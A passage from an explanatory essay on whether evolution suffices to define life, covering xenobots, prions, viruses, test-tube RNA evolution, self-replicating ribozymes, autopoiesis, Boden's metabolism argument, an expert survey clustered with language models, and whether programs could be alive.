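Copying without heredity is also possible in living material. Xenobots are clusters of frog cells that swim using beating hairs. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard put xenobots in a dish of loose frog cells, and the xenobots swept the cells into piles. The larger piles developed into new swimming clusters, some of which made piles in turn. Round clusters replicated for at most two generations. A computer search for better shapes found a C shape that replicated for up to four.

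But the C-shaped xenobots had round offspring. The parents only gathered loose cells into piles, and the frog genome already in those cells determined what a pile would become. A xenobot with a useful new shape cannot pass that shape on, so a population of xenobots would not evolve, although its cells are certainly alive.

Prions are harder to classify. They are misfolded proteins that cause diseases such as scrapie in sheep, and they multiply by making normal copies of the same protein misfold in the same way. The protein can misfold in several ways, each of which tends to reproduce itself, so prions come in strains. In 2010 Jiali Li, Charles Weissmann and colleagues moved prions from mouse brains into cultured cells. Strains suited to the cells took over, and the change reversed when the team returned the prions to brains. The drug swainsonine favoured a resistant strain, which became less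 common again after the drug was removed.

Prions evolve by natural selection without genes of their own, and they meet Lewontin's three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia even describes their evolution as cumulative. Yet a prion has few heritable states, because a protein can misfold stably in only so many ways and the host's gene fixes its sequence. Prions therefore meet a criterion that requires only Lewontin's conditions, but not one that requires unlimited heredity. Since hardly anyone considers a misfolded protein alive, prions are a good reason to prefer the stricter criterion.

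### Viruses

Viruses meet the criterion of unlimited heredity. HIV becomes resistant to drugs in much the same way as gut bacteria do, and a viral genome of several thousand letters has far more possible sequences than evolution could ever try. Viruses are a hard case because they depend on cells to copy them. Outside a cell, a virus particle is a protein coat around some DNA or RNA, with no metabolism. To multiply, it has to get its genes into a cell, whose ribosomes use them to make viral proteins.

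In 2009 the biologists David Moreira and Purificación López-García argued that cells evolve viruses, which do not evolve by themselves. Taken literally, this is wrong about the many viruses that have genes for their own copying enzymes and so help produce their own mutations. It also puts too much weight on where the copying machinery comes from, because selection among viruses depends on differences between their sequences, whatever does the copying. Still, they are right that viruses would not evolve without cells.

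The French microbiologist Patrick Forterre regards the infected cell, which he calls a virocell, as the living thing, and the virus particle as only something like a seed. The comparison is imperfect, because a seed contains living cells. An infected bacterium may stop dividing and use its machinery to make hundreds of virus particles instead of two daughter cells. The virocell has a metabolism, and its particles turn other cells into virocells that resemble it, so virocells reproduce and evolve. On this view, viruses have a stage that meets both the evolutionary criterion and the main alternatives to it.

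Joyce reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In his interview with Mullen, he says that a virus can provide all the information its evolution requires only together with its host cell. He is mainly expanding the living unit to include the host, rather than denying that viruses are alive.

"Self-replicating" cannot mean doing all of one's own copying, because *Chlamydia*, a bacterium that everyone considers alive, multiplies only inside the cells of other organisms, and no animal can make all its own nutrients. A weaker, more reasonable requirement is that a thing's own structure must determine what its copies are like and affect how often it is copied. Viruses meet this requirement, and a program that spreads through computers it did not build could meet it too.

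Joyce's own requirement is stricter. He allows the system to include the copying machinery only if that machinery is also evolving. A virus and its host together meet this requirement, since both evolve, but viral RNA copied in a test tube by a purified enzyme does not, because the enzyme isn't evolving.

### Spiegelman's RNA

The test-tube case is a real experiment, which the American molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman ran in 1965. He had isolated Qβ replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA genes of Qβ, a virus that infects *E. coli*. He mixed viral RNA with the replicase and the building blocks of RNA, let the RNA multiply, and moved a little of the product to a fresh tube. After fifteen transfers, according to the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969*, almost none of the original RNA remained. The RNA in the last tube could still make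 virus particles when he put it into bacteria without cell walls.

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, then asked what would happen to RNA selected only for how fast it multiplied. They shortened the time between transfers, which favoured the molecules that finished copying first. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. *Protein engineering*, a 2026 review, reports that it multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor. The shortened RNA no longer coded for any protein, according to *Viruses and Evolution*. Because every tube was already supplied with replicase, a gene for making it only added length to copy.

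The same article reports a greater shortening, from 4,217 letters to 218. The second number seems to be the length of a smaller variant that Spiegelman's laboratory sequenced a few years later.

Evolution in a test tube does not always produce simpler molecules. Spiegelman's group also obtained RNA that resisted ethidium bromide, a chemical that interferes with copying. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* describes a later system, also reliant on protein enzymes, in which Martin Wright and Joyce took an RNA through 300 rounds of transfer. The RNA gained 15 mutations and became about 10,000 times better at joining itself to another piece of RNA, a reaction its copying depended on. But in another run, a small RNA that had lost this ability multiplied faster by a different route and took over within hours.

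Spiegelman's RNA is the most awkward case that the evolutionary criterion includes. Its molecules vary, inherit their sequences and compete. They are long enough for unlimited heredity, and their sequence affects how fast they multiply. The RNA therefore meets the weaker requirement that viruses also meet, yet few people would call it alive. The reason cannot simply be that something else copies it, because that would exclude viruses too. Joyce's requirement provides a better reason, which is that the replicase cannot evolve in the tube.

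In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, the RNA had to provide the replicase itself. It carried the gene for the main part of Qβ replicase, and a purified set of *E. coli* components made the protein from this gene inside water droplets about two thousandths of a millimetre across. Shorter RNAs without a working gene soon appeared and used the full-length RNAs' replicase, just as viruses use the machinery of cells. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, one starting RNA of this kind evolved into five coexisting lineages, some of them parasites. This is much richer evolution than Spiegelman saw. But the *E. coli* components contain far more borrowed information than one replicase does, and they cannot evolve in the droplets either.

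### RNA enzymes that copy each other

Joyce and his student Tracey Lincoln removed proteins from the copying. Some RNA strands, called RNA enzymes or ribozymes, fold into shapes that speed up chemical reactions. In the system they published in 2009, an RNA enzyme, E, binds two shorter pieces of RNA and joins them into a partner enzyme, E′. The partner then joins two other pieces to make a new E. Starting from a few molecules, the pair multiplies exponentially as long as the experimenters supply the pieces.

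To get evolution, the experimenters needed variety. In *Self-sustained Evolution of RNA*, Joyce describes a mixture of 12 such pairs. Each enzyme recognises its pieces by two short sequences, which Joyce calls genes, and each gene is attached to its own version of the part of the molecule that joins the pieces. Now and then an enzyme joins two mismatched pieces, producing a new combination that can be copied in the same way. Twelve versions of each gene allow 144 combinations, of which 132 were not in the starting mixture.

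Lincoln and Joyce let the population grow twentyfold, then moved a twentieth of it to a fresh supply of pieces. They did this 20 times in 100 hours, for a total growth of about 10²⁶-fold. New combinations took over, and three of them made up a third of the final population. These three grew fastest in the mixture, and an error in copying one of them tended to produce another of the three.

"This is not alive," Joyce told *Scientific American* in "Evolution in a Bottle." His molecules had improved the function that he and Lincoln designed into them but had not evolved a new one, largely because there were so few types of molecule. Recombination reshuffles the genes that the chemists supply but never creates new ones. Joyce's group also tried 4,096 combinations, and that population grew tenfold in seven hours, but more variety makes it harder for each enzyme to find its matching pieces among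 thousands of wrong ones.

Joyce (2012), in *Bit by Bit*, adds a test based on how much heritable information arose within the system. If a position could equally well hold any of RNA's four letters, specifying it takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a particular sequence of n letters represents up to 2n bits. A molecule that copies itself perfectly and has no possible variants represents none. Lincoln and Joyce's enzymes have 12 variable base pairs, or 24 bits. They also need 30 fixed letters, or 60 bits, which the chemists provide and selection cannot alter. Only 24 of the 84 bits, less than a third, count as the system's own. Joyce requires more than half for a new form of life, so he concludes that his system is not one.

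Counting bits shows whether something is a separate instance of life or an offshoot of ours, which is a different question from whether it is alive. Joyce applies this test to the bacterium that Craig Venter's team made in 2010 by putting a synthetic genome into a cell. He denies that it was a new form of life, because the genome was a close copy of that of *Mycoplasma mycoides* and so nearly all its bits came from existing life. But the bacterium was surely alive. Since a system can fail this test and still be fully alive, only Joyce's complaint about new functions is a reason for calling the 2009 system lifeless.

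### The search for RNA that copies itself

A replicator that joins two ready-made halves can produce little new variation. To copy arbitrary sequences, an RNA enzyme must move along a template and add one or a few letters at a time, as Qβ replicase does. Such an enzyme is called a polymerase ribozyme.

In *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024) used two polymerases made of RNA to copy the hammerhead, a small RNA that cuts other RNA. In each round, the polymerase made the hammerhead's complementary strand, then copied that strand to make new hammerheads. The researchers kept the ones that could still cut. They ran eight rounds with an older polymerase, which copied 81.4% of letters correctly over a full cycle, and eight with a newer one, which copied 89.1% correctly.

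Because the older polymerase was slightly less accurate, the sequences it copied drifted towards randomness and almost lost the ability to cut. The sequences copied by the newer one kept that ability, and new variants appeared among them that were three to eight times as fit as the original. These variants cut somewhat less well but were much easier to copy.

Eigen's formula shows roughly why. Of the 27 letters the polymerase had to copy, 10 tolerate no change. The chance of copying all ten correctly is 0.814¹⁰, or 13%, for the older polymerase and 0.891¹⁰, or 32%, for the newer one. If only those ten letters count, a working hammerhead needs about an eightfold advantage over its rivals to persist with the older polymerase and about a threefold advantage with the newer one.

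The evolving hammerhead still depended on other molecules to copy it. The polymerase did not copy itself, and protein enzymes multiplied the survivors between rounds, although in a control experiment these enzymes did not noticeably favour particular sequences. Papastavrou and colleagues estimate that copying the 182-letter polymerase would take 97 to 98% accuracy. They present RNA-based life as something still to be made, so Joyce does not count this system as alive either.

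A much shorter polymerase would be easier to copy. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (2026), Gianni, Kwok and colleagues searched several trillion random sequences. After 18 rounds of selection, they arrived at one with only 45 letters, which they named QT45. It works in partly frozen salt water at −7°C and adds letters three at a time.

To copy itself, such a molecule has to fold up to act as an enzyme but unfold to act as a template. It also tends to stick to its complementary strand, which prevents it from doing either. Gianni and colleagues eased these problems by adjusting the supply of three-letter pieces, which hold the template open. Given all 64 possible pieces, QT45 made its complementary strand with 94.1% accuracy per letter. In a separate reaction, it made a copy of itself from that strand, but the researchers supplied only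 the pieces it needed, along with one ready-made piece of six letters. Each reaction took 72 days and yielded about 0.2%.

Specialists disagree about how significant this is. Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, argues that QT45 demonstrates that ribozymes can replicate themselves, and rates this part of the case for an early RNA world as very strong. Szokoli, Hingey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryo-EM of a nucleotide-polymerizing ribozyme enables its predictive improvement*, grant that ribozymes working with three-letter pieces have made full copies of themselves, but point out that none can yet do so from single letters. Higgs is asking whether RNA could once have replicated itself, and showing each half of the cycle separately is strong evidence that it could. But the evolutionary criterion requires both halves to run together, generation after generation, and so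 far they have not.

Gianni and colleagues calculate that at QT45's present accuracy, working versions would make up less than 0.5% of an evolving population, compared with about 12% if accuracy rose to 97.4%. QT45 is also too slow, and a population that copied itself at this rate would die out. Its half-life under standard conditions is about 117 days, so roughly a third of it would decay in the 72 days that each reaction took to reach a yield of 0.2%.

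## Whether evolving is enough, and whether life can be defined at all

Spiegelman's RNA and Joyce's enzymes evolved in tubes that chemists kept stocked with ready-made parts. A bacterium makes its own parts out of simple food and replaces them as they wear out. Under the main rival to the evolutionary criterion, the bacterium is alive because it maintains itself in this way, and living systems usually, but not necessarily, go on to reproduce and evolve.

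### Two models of a thing that makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this property autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components. These components keep regenerating the network and form a boundary that makes it a distinct unit. Maturana and Varela held that a system is alive if and only if it is autopoietic in physical space.

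Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, describes a computer model that Milan Zeleny built in 1977 to show how such a network could form. It contains units of substrate (the raw material), a few catalysts, and links, which move about on a grid:

1. When a catalyst meets two units of substrate, it turns them into one link.
2. Links bond into chains, and eventually a chain closes into a ring, or membrane, with the catalyst inside.
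3. Substrate can pass through the membrane, but catalysts and loose links cannot. The catalyst therefore stays inside and makes more links from the substrate that drifts in.
4. Now and then a link in the membrane breaks down into substrate. Other links then bond across the gap and repair it.

The membrane depends on the catalyst for new links and keeps the catalyst from drifting away. But neither Zeleny nor Maturana and Varela considered the model alive, because its cell does not exist in physical space.

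Maturana and Varela left reproduction and evolution out of their definition of life as autopoiesis because a thing must exist as a unit before it can reproduce. They suggested that the first cells multiplied only by accident, when an outside force broke one in two and both halves survived. Cells that broke more easily would have left more descendants, until nearly all cells could reproduce. This is a reasonable guess about the order of events, but it relies on natural selection, which requires daughter cells to inherit the tendency to break. Autopoiesis alone does not guarantee that they will.

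The Hungarian chemical engineer Tibor Gánti included heredity from the start. His chemoton, a theoretical model of a minimal cell that he developed in the 1970s, has three linked parts:

- **A metabolic cycle** takes in food molecules and expels waste. Each turn makes more of the cycle's own molecules, as well as raw material for the other two parts.
- **A template**, which is a chain molecule, directs the assembly of a copy of itself from some of this raw material. Each unit that joins the new chain releases a by-product.
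- **A membrane** encloses everything. It grows when the by-product combines with the rest of the raw material.

The membrane can grow only as the template copies itself, so the two stay in step. Once the membrane's area and contents have both doubled, the membrane is too large to form a sphere around the contents, so it pinches into two. If the template contains more than one kind of unit, their order can vary, and the daughters inherit that order.

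Gánti also accounted for living things that cannot reproduce, such as mules. As Ruiz-Mirazo, Peretó and Moreno (2010) explain in *Defining Life or Bringing Biology to Life*, he separated absolute criteria, which every living thing meets at every moment of its life, from potential criteria, which the living world needs in order to last. Metabolism and an information-carrying part are absolute criteria. Reproduction and the capacity to evolve are potential criteria, so an individual can lack them and still be alive.

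### Boden's argument from metabolism

Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, prefers to speak of metabolism, a word she says can mean three things. In the weakest sense, it means dependence on energy, which every running program has, since it stops when someone unplugs the computer. In a stronger sense, an individual has its own supply of energy, which it spends on its activities. Elmer and Elsie, two robot "tortoises" that Grey Walter built around 1950, met this condition by interrupting their activities to recharge their batteries. Biologists usually mean a third, still stronger sense, in which an organism uses and budgets energy to build and maintain its own body. The tortoises did not do this, since Walter built their bodies.

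Her argument runs as follows:

1. Metabolism is necessary for life. Common sense assumes so, and advances in biochemistry have only strengthened the assumption.
2. The relevant kind of metabolism is the biologists' kind, because one of biology's main tasks is to explain how living bodies come to exist and persist.
3. Building and maintaining a body takes matter and a web of chemical reactions. The organism has to make new molecules, take in energy to counter its constant tendency to fall apart, and usually store energy and dispose of waste.
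4. A creature that exists only in a computer does none of this.
5. Therefore no such creature is alive.

Strong artificial life is the thesis that some artificial systems would really be alive. Boden concludes that the thesis is false for programs, but she allows that artificial organisms with an unfamiliar chemistry could be alive.

Parasites that build their own bodies are consistent with the first premise, even though they live off other organisms. A tapeworm builds its own tissue out of its host's food, and even *Chlamydia* assembles its own cells. Boden's requirement concerns what an organism does with its supplies, so these parasites meet it. The requirement does exclude virus particles, because they build nothing.

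Dormant spores are a better objection. Some spores and seeds revive after centuries, and their chemistry may have stopped completely while they were dormant. Boden answers that metabolism doesn't have to be continuous, and that a spore is alive if it could still metabolise in the right conditions. Maturana and Varela cannot say this, because for them any loss of autopoiesis is death, so a spore whose chemistry had stopped completely would have died and then come back to life. Boden's answer is more sensible, but it treats metabolism as a capacity, much as the NASA definition treats evolution, so she can hardly object to the evolutionary criterion for relying on capacities.

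Defenders of digital life could also reply that programs have energy budgets. In the 1990s computer game *Creatures*, animals called norns each had a simulated body chemistry with 255 substances and a version of glucose metabolism. The game's main designer, Steve Grand, regarded norns as primitive forms of life. Boden replies that a norn contains no actual glucose and that its energy is only simulated.

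The reply would be stronger if it appealed to processor time and memory, which are real, limited resources that a program needs to keep running. But this only makes the program comparable to Walter's tortoises, because it uses these resources for activity and does not make the chips it runs on. A program that constantly repaired its own code would come closer to maintaining a body, if a stored pattern can be a body.

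Boden is right that anything with a self-maintaining body must metabolise, but it doesn't follow that every living thing must have a body. She says that weakening the metabolism requirement begs the question, because only someone who already regards life as an abstract pattern would do so. But insisting on the requirement also begs the question, because only someone who already regards life as bodily would insist on it. Her argument is convincing about organisms but much less so about programs.

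Boden also objects to the evolutionary criterion. She argues that if living things must evolve by definition, then creationism, the belief that God made each species separately, contradicts itself, when it should be a claim that evidence could refute. This argument works only against definitions that require a history of evolution. A specially created species could still be capable of evolving, which is all the NASA definition requires. Her other example, an organism engineered to feed, grow and copy itself perfectly, so that it never varies, is harder to answer. Boden admits that such an organism may be physically impossible, but she doubts that the meaning of "life" excludes it.

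### Requiring both

*A Universal Definition of Life* (Ruiz-Mirazo, Peretó and Moreno, 2004) combines the two ideas by defining a living being as "any autonomous system with open-ended evolutionary capacities". An autonomous system builds and maintains itself by using energy-releasing reactions to drive reactions that need energy. Its evolution is open-ended if only physics and a finite environment limit how much its descendants can vary and how complex they can become.

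One argument for combining the NASA definition with autopoiesis is that neither is enough alone. The NASA definition doesn't specify what kind of material organisation could start to evolve, and a population of bare replicating molecules could meet it. Autopoiesis leaves out the energy that self-production needs, and an autopoietic system without genes has no reliable way to record its improvements.

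They also argue that the halves depend on each other, because self-maintaining cells had to come first and heredity later enabled them to persist. Their account begins with a chemical network that has a membrane, catalysts and molecules that carry energy. Such cells can grow and divide, but the more complex they become, the more often division goes wrong. Template molecules solve this problem by copying complex parts reliably.

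One molecule can't easily be both a good template and a good catalyst, because a template should keep much the same shape whatever its sequence, while a catalyst needs a shape that depends closely on its sequence. QT45 has a version of this problem. Modern cells avoid it by dividing the work between DNA and proteins, which the genetic code connects. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues think that evolution becomes open-ended only with this arrangement, so they date the origin of life to the genetic code.

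Requiring life to use separate materials for genes and enzymes is too strict. It would exclude a cell whose genes and enzymes were both made of RNA, even if the cell fed, divided and evolved by natural selection. Proponents of the requirement themselves wonder whether anyone who found a much simpler self-maintaining cell on Mars could refuse to call it living. Their reason for requiring two materials is the conflict between acting as a template and acting as a catalyst, which comes from the way molecules fold. This reason does not apply to programs, because a computer can run a program and copy it from the same stored symbols.

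Their treatment of the mule is more useful. A mule cannot breed, but its cells contain all the machinery of heredity, and cloning could get around its sterility. This test depends on the animal itself rather than its ancestry, so a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a mule would also pass. Defenders of the evolutionary criterion could use this test instead of appealing to lineage, although it doesn't distinguish a live mule from a dead one either.

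| | Evolutionary criterion | Self-maintenance | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mule | Alive, through its lineage or its hereditary machinery | Alive | Alive |
| Virus | Alive, if a host may do the copying | Not alive | Not alive |
| Flame | Not alive, because it has no heredity | Not alive, because it does not build its own parts | Not alive |
| Self-copying program | Alive, if its copies inherit mutations and can vary almost without limit | Not alive, on Boden's account | Not alive |

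Whether a flame maintains itself is harder to decide than the table suggests. A candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, keeps its shape and gives off waste. But a candle maker provides the wick and wax that control the flame's fuel supply, whereas a cell makes the membrane that controls its own supply.

None of the three criteria separates the virus from the program, so anyone who calls viruses alive because they evolve needs another reason to deny that a program with the same abilities is alive. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues exclude programs because they think real self-construction is difficult, and perhaps impossible, outside chemistry.

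### Doubts about defining life

Some philosophers think these disputes cannot end because nobody is yet in a position to define life. Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining 'Life'*, compare the situation to defining water before anyone knew about molecules. People could then list only its observed properties, such as being wet and transparent, and such a list can mislead. Alchemists called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or "strong water", and it took a theory of matter to show that it was not a kind of water (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Cleland and Chyba think biologists similarly need a theory of living systems before a definition can settle anything.

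All known organisms probably share an ancestor, so biologists have only one example of life to study. In *Life without definitions*, Cleland (2012) warns that this example may not be representative. She suggests searching for further examples using tentative criteria that searchers are ready to revise, because a definition might cause them to overlook unfamiliar life.

Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues reply that biologists today know far more about organisms than anyone in the seventeenth century knew about water. That is true, but more facts about one example of life do not show which of its features are universal. A better reply is that part of the missing theory already exists in Lewontin's conditions and Eigen's error threshold. Neither is specific to DNA, and both would hold for evolving populations on any planet. However, they explain how populations change, and biology has no equally general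 theory of how organisms maintain themselves. Cleland and Chyba's warning therefore applies more strongly to definitions based on self-maintenance.

Machery (2012), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, argues that even a better theory would not settle the definition of life. A definition must capture either the everyday concept of life or a scientific one. He says psychological evidence shows that the everyday concept has no definition, because people's judgements about what is alive do not follow a fixed set of conditions. A scientific definition may be possible, but Machery considers it pointless because evolutionary biologists, molecular biologists, astrobiologists and others use the word for different purposes and need not agree on one meaning.

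The first half of this dilemma is a good reason not to test definitions only by what sounds odd, as Carroll did with his organism that could not reproduce. The second half is weaker, because a definition can be useful within one science, as NASA's is for planning a search, even if Machery is right that no single definition will suit every science.

Part of the disagreement also comes from people answering different questions. The philosopher Emily Parke, whose distinctions the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, separates definitions in three ways:

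- Some apply to individuals first, and others to populations or whole planets first.
- Some require particular materials, and others require only that a thing work in a certain way.
- Some draw a sharp line, and others allow degrees of being alive.

Boden starts with individuals and requires chemistry, whereas the evolutionary criterion starts with populations, accepts any material and allows degrees of life. The dispute over the mule is mostly about whether to start with individuals or populations, and the dispute over programs is mostly about whether the material matters, so an argument that settles one may have no bearing on the other.

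Pluralists would accept several kinds of life rather than look for a single definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions "Metabolic Life" and "Evolutionary Life" as possible replacements for the word "life". A virus would then have evolutionary life but not metabolic life, and there would be no further fact about whether it was really alive.

Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues would object that the two kinds of life are too closely connected to separate. Viruses are partial evidence against this, because they evolve indefinitely without a metabolism, though only among cells that have one. Pluralism suits the artificial cases well, since it replaces one vague question with two answerable ones. But if any interesting property can define its own kind of life, calling a program alive is uninformative.

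### What 68 experts said

For *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) asked scientists and philosophers to define life in about three sentences. *Biological Theory* published the study in 2026. The team hand-picked respondents who had written relevant papers, and collected 68 definitions. Forty-one respondents worked in the United States and nine in Britain. Two respondents, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Michael Levin, were also members of the team.

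Three language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, then scored every pair of definitions from −1, for opposed ideas, to 1, for close agreement. Each model scored each pair six times, three in each order, and the team averaged all 18 scores. A clustering program joined the two most similar definitions, then the next most similar definitions or groups, and so on. The team stopped where further merging would have combined clearly different ideas, which left eight clusters, and Claude wrote their titles.

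| Cluster | Definitions | Main idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive Autonomy | 24 | A self-maintaining system that processes information and pursues goals |
| Dissipative Self-Organizing Systems | 21 | A bounded process that uses energy to organise and maintain itself |
| Self-Replicating Thermodynamic Systems | 8 | A self-sustaining physical system that reproduces |
| Self-Sustaining Dynamic Patterns | 4 | A pattern that recreates the conditions for its own existence |
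| Pragmatic Definitional Skepticism | 4 | Definitions are tools for particular purposes |
| Informational Self-Replication | 3 | Information that copies itself |
| Dynamic Relational Process | 2 | Movement and exchange with others |
| Perceptual Categorization | 2 | A category that observers impose |

The idea closest to the evolutionary criterion, which the physicist Chris Adami words as "information that can replicate itself", thus belongs to one of the smallest clusters. But it has more support than the cluster's size suggests. When the team sorted the definitions by hand, 14 of the 68 involved replication, reproduction, evolution or heredity, and many of these fell into the larger clusters because they also mentioned other things.

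The clusters also vary between models. All three models agreed on whether to group or separate two definitions for only 53.7% of pairs. According to Bender and colleagues' supplementary files, Claude put Adami in a group of four, Llama put him in a group of three, and GPT-4o put him in a group of nine that included Agüera y Arcas.

Bender and colleagues do not claim that their sample is representative. Their team includes Levin, who is known for arguing that cells and tissues have a kind of cognition, so they may well have invited many people who think about life in those terms. Trifonov's word count pointed to reproduction and variation, while this survey points to self-maintenance and agency, and both results probably depend heavily on whose definitions were included. The survey is better evidence that experts disagree, and that 54% of these definitions treat life as a matter of degree,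 than that any particular definition is right.

### Extending a definition fairly

Whichever criterion for life one prefers, applying it to machines is fair only if they face the same tests as organisms. Koh and Ling's definition shows how easily those tests can become inconsistent. It requires a living thing to have an energy system that sustains it. They cite *E. coli*'s use of glucose as an energy source, but for a computer virus they rely on the computer scientist Eugene Spafford's argument that it uses electricity and processor cycles. The virus's use of electricity is metabolism only in the weakest of Boden's senses, which would also include a desk lamp's.

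A fair extension also avoids clauses added only to produce the desired verdict. Koh and Ling add a sentence to their definition that counts an incomplete system as alive if it contains a program and can take over a complete system for its own ends. Under this addition, viruses count as alive, and then so do computer viruses. One can test such a clause on a case it was not written for. Venter's synthetic genome took over the cell that received it, so by this clause a tube of purified DNA would be alive.

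The rule applies equally to clauses that exclude things, such as "chemical" in the NASA definition, if anyone uses that word to show that programs cannot be alive. The requirement of unlimited heredity is easier to defend because, although it conveniently excludes prions, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith had an independent reason for it.

Finally, the extension should be informative, meaning that what biologists have learned about living things should also hold for the new ones. If a population of programs belongs with bacteria and viruses, it should lose its adaptations when the mutation rate rises too high. Programs that no longer need part of their code should tend to shed it when shorter programs copy faster, as Spiegelman's RNA did. Parasites should appear wherever one program can use another's copying machinery. Experimenters can test these predictions about populations. The evolutionary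 criterion gives no similar reason to expect that a single program will heal when damaged or die when switched off.

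## Whether a living thing must be made of chemicals

Biologists usually learn about organisms by taking them apart, whereas artificial life researchers try to build lifelike systems. *Synthetic Biology*, an essay by the biologist Thomas Ray, lists three materials for this: hardware such as robots, software, and "wetware" such as evolving molecules, which include Joyce's RNA enzymes. Most scientists and philosophers accept that people could in principle create life, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they disagree about whether a program could be alive.

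Many programs that model life are only aids to thinking. The philosopher Elliott Sober points out in *Learning from functionalism* (2010, a reprint of an early-1990s essay) that a computer can calculate how a bridge behaves under stress without being a bridge. Population geneticists have used computers in this way since the 1960s. The claim that such programs are useful models, known as weak artificial life, is fairly uncontroversial, although Maynard Smith once called the field "basically a fact-free science" (quoted in Rocha, *the logical mechanisms of life*, 2026).

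Strong artificial life is a much bolder thesis. Christopher Langton, one of the field's founders, hoped to build computer models that would no longer merely represent living things but would be "examples of life themselves". For programs, the argument has three premises:

1. Anything that copies itself with heritable variation, and can therefore evolve by natural selection, is alive.
2. These abilities depend on how a thing is organised, and different materials can have the same organisation.
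3. Some programs physically have this organisation in a computer's memory.
4. Therefore some programs are alive.

The second premise comes from Langton, who observes in *Artificial Life* that biology is not restricted in principle to carbon-based life, the only kind available to study. He assumes that an organism's "logical form" can be separated from its material, and that being alive is a property of the form.

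In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) counted a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. He set out to "synthesize rather than simulate life". His system, Tierra, is a block of computer memory in which short programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for memory and processor time.

The physicist Chris Adami, in *On Modelling Life*, took self-replicating programs to be a "minimal living system". His method was to build a model that seems alive and remove features until it no longer does. The features whose removal has this effect are the ones that define life, and he named self-replication of information and mutation among them. But the method assumes that the model is alive, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that.

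### Things that evolve and seem lifeless

In *What is “life”, at last* (2007), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, the philosopher John Wilkins rejects the first premise. He says that ideas are "obviously not alive" because they have no metabolism, and he says the same of genetic algorithms, which solve problems by breeding candidate solutions. Both evolve, and he concludes in the comments that the ability to evolve is necessary for life but not sufficient.

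Ray also denies that most genetic algorithms are alive, but for other reasons. The simulator copies the candidates, which contain no copying mechanism, and the programmer fixes in advance which genes exist and what counts as success. The first reason is weak, because cells copy viruses in much the same way. The second is better, because evolution can run out of new combinations when the list of genes and variants is fixed. Such an algorithm meets Lewontin's conditions but lacks unlimited heredity.

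Ideas are a harder case because they can vary without any obvious limit. A defender of the evolutionary criterion must either show that people copy ideas too inaccurately for them to qualify or accept that some ideas are alive. Wilkins doubts that units of culture are always replicators. But written texts pass on their exact wording, and editors and readers affect how many copies there are. Koh and Ling therefore need a reason beyond the evolutionary criterion for refusing to call songs and scientific papers alive.

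One reader of the post, who uses genetic algorithms in his work, was happy to call his evolved agents alive and to accept "semi-living" things. Wilkins had already told another reader that calling everything that evolves "alive" was at least consistent, but not a good use of the word. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether "life" is a helpful name for what the agents do.

Wilkins prefers to define life on Earth by pointing to its two most distantly related organisms and including everything descended from their last common ancestor. He expects that people would extend the word "life" to things found in Jupiter's clouds if those things did enough of what organisms do. People could extend it to programs in the same way, since the procedure doesn't require chemistry, but Wilkins thinks that existing programs do too little to qualify.

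### Why the NASA definition says "chemical"

The NASA panel kept to chemistry partly because it was planning a search. Joyce told Mullen that searchers should think "not just" about chemicals but about how they form a system with a molecular memory that makes Darwinian evolution possible. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* reports that Benner calls such a definition a "definition-theory", meaning one that contains a theory. The panel's definition guides astrobiologists towards chemical networks that can support evolution.

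Benner believes that a living thing must be made of chemicals, but he would give up this theory at once if space travellers met and talked to beings made of pure energy. He therefore treats the chemical requirement as a prediction that evidence could refute.

The prediction may well be right about life that arises without a maker. A lifeless planet has chemicals, but computers can exist only after something evolves that can build them. However, this doesn't show that a program written by a chemical organism cannot be alive. Carl Sagan warned in 1970 that definitions tied to our own biochemistry risk "Earth chauvinism".

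A principled reason for requiring chemistry would have to explain what chemistry does for a living thing that nothing else could. Boden's argument from metabolism is the best attempt. Benner describes metabolism as the use of free energy to turn outside matter into inside matter, which would also exclude programs. But needing a metabolism is a reason to add self-maintenance to the criterion, since copying and selection do not obviously require an organism to build its own body.

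### Organisation and its material

Sober compares strong artificial life with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, so creatures with different brains could share it. The comparison supports Langton because many biological kinds are not tied to one material. Wings, for example, can be made of feathers or skin.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* that functionalism alone does not imply that a computer could be conscious by running the right program. One must also assume that a digital program can perform the relevant functions. The argument for strong artificial life has a similar gap, because its second premise does not establish its third.

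Thompson (1997), in *Symbol Grounding*, reports an example from the philosopher John Searle that illustrates the difference. A thermostat can be made from many materials, but it has to regulate an actual temperature. A program that calculates what a thermostat would do is not a thermostat unless someone connects it to a heater. Addition has no such physical requirement, so anything that calculates a sum has performed addition.

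Sober's comparison also raises the question of which properties of life are relational, meaning that a thing has them only in relation to something else. Being a predator is relational, for example, because a predator needs prey. A program whose prey is a number standing for a rabbit has not caught anything real. But when one program takes over memory that another was using, both programs are real, and the second has lost something it needed.

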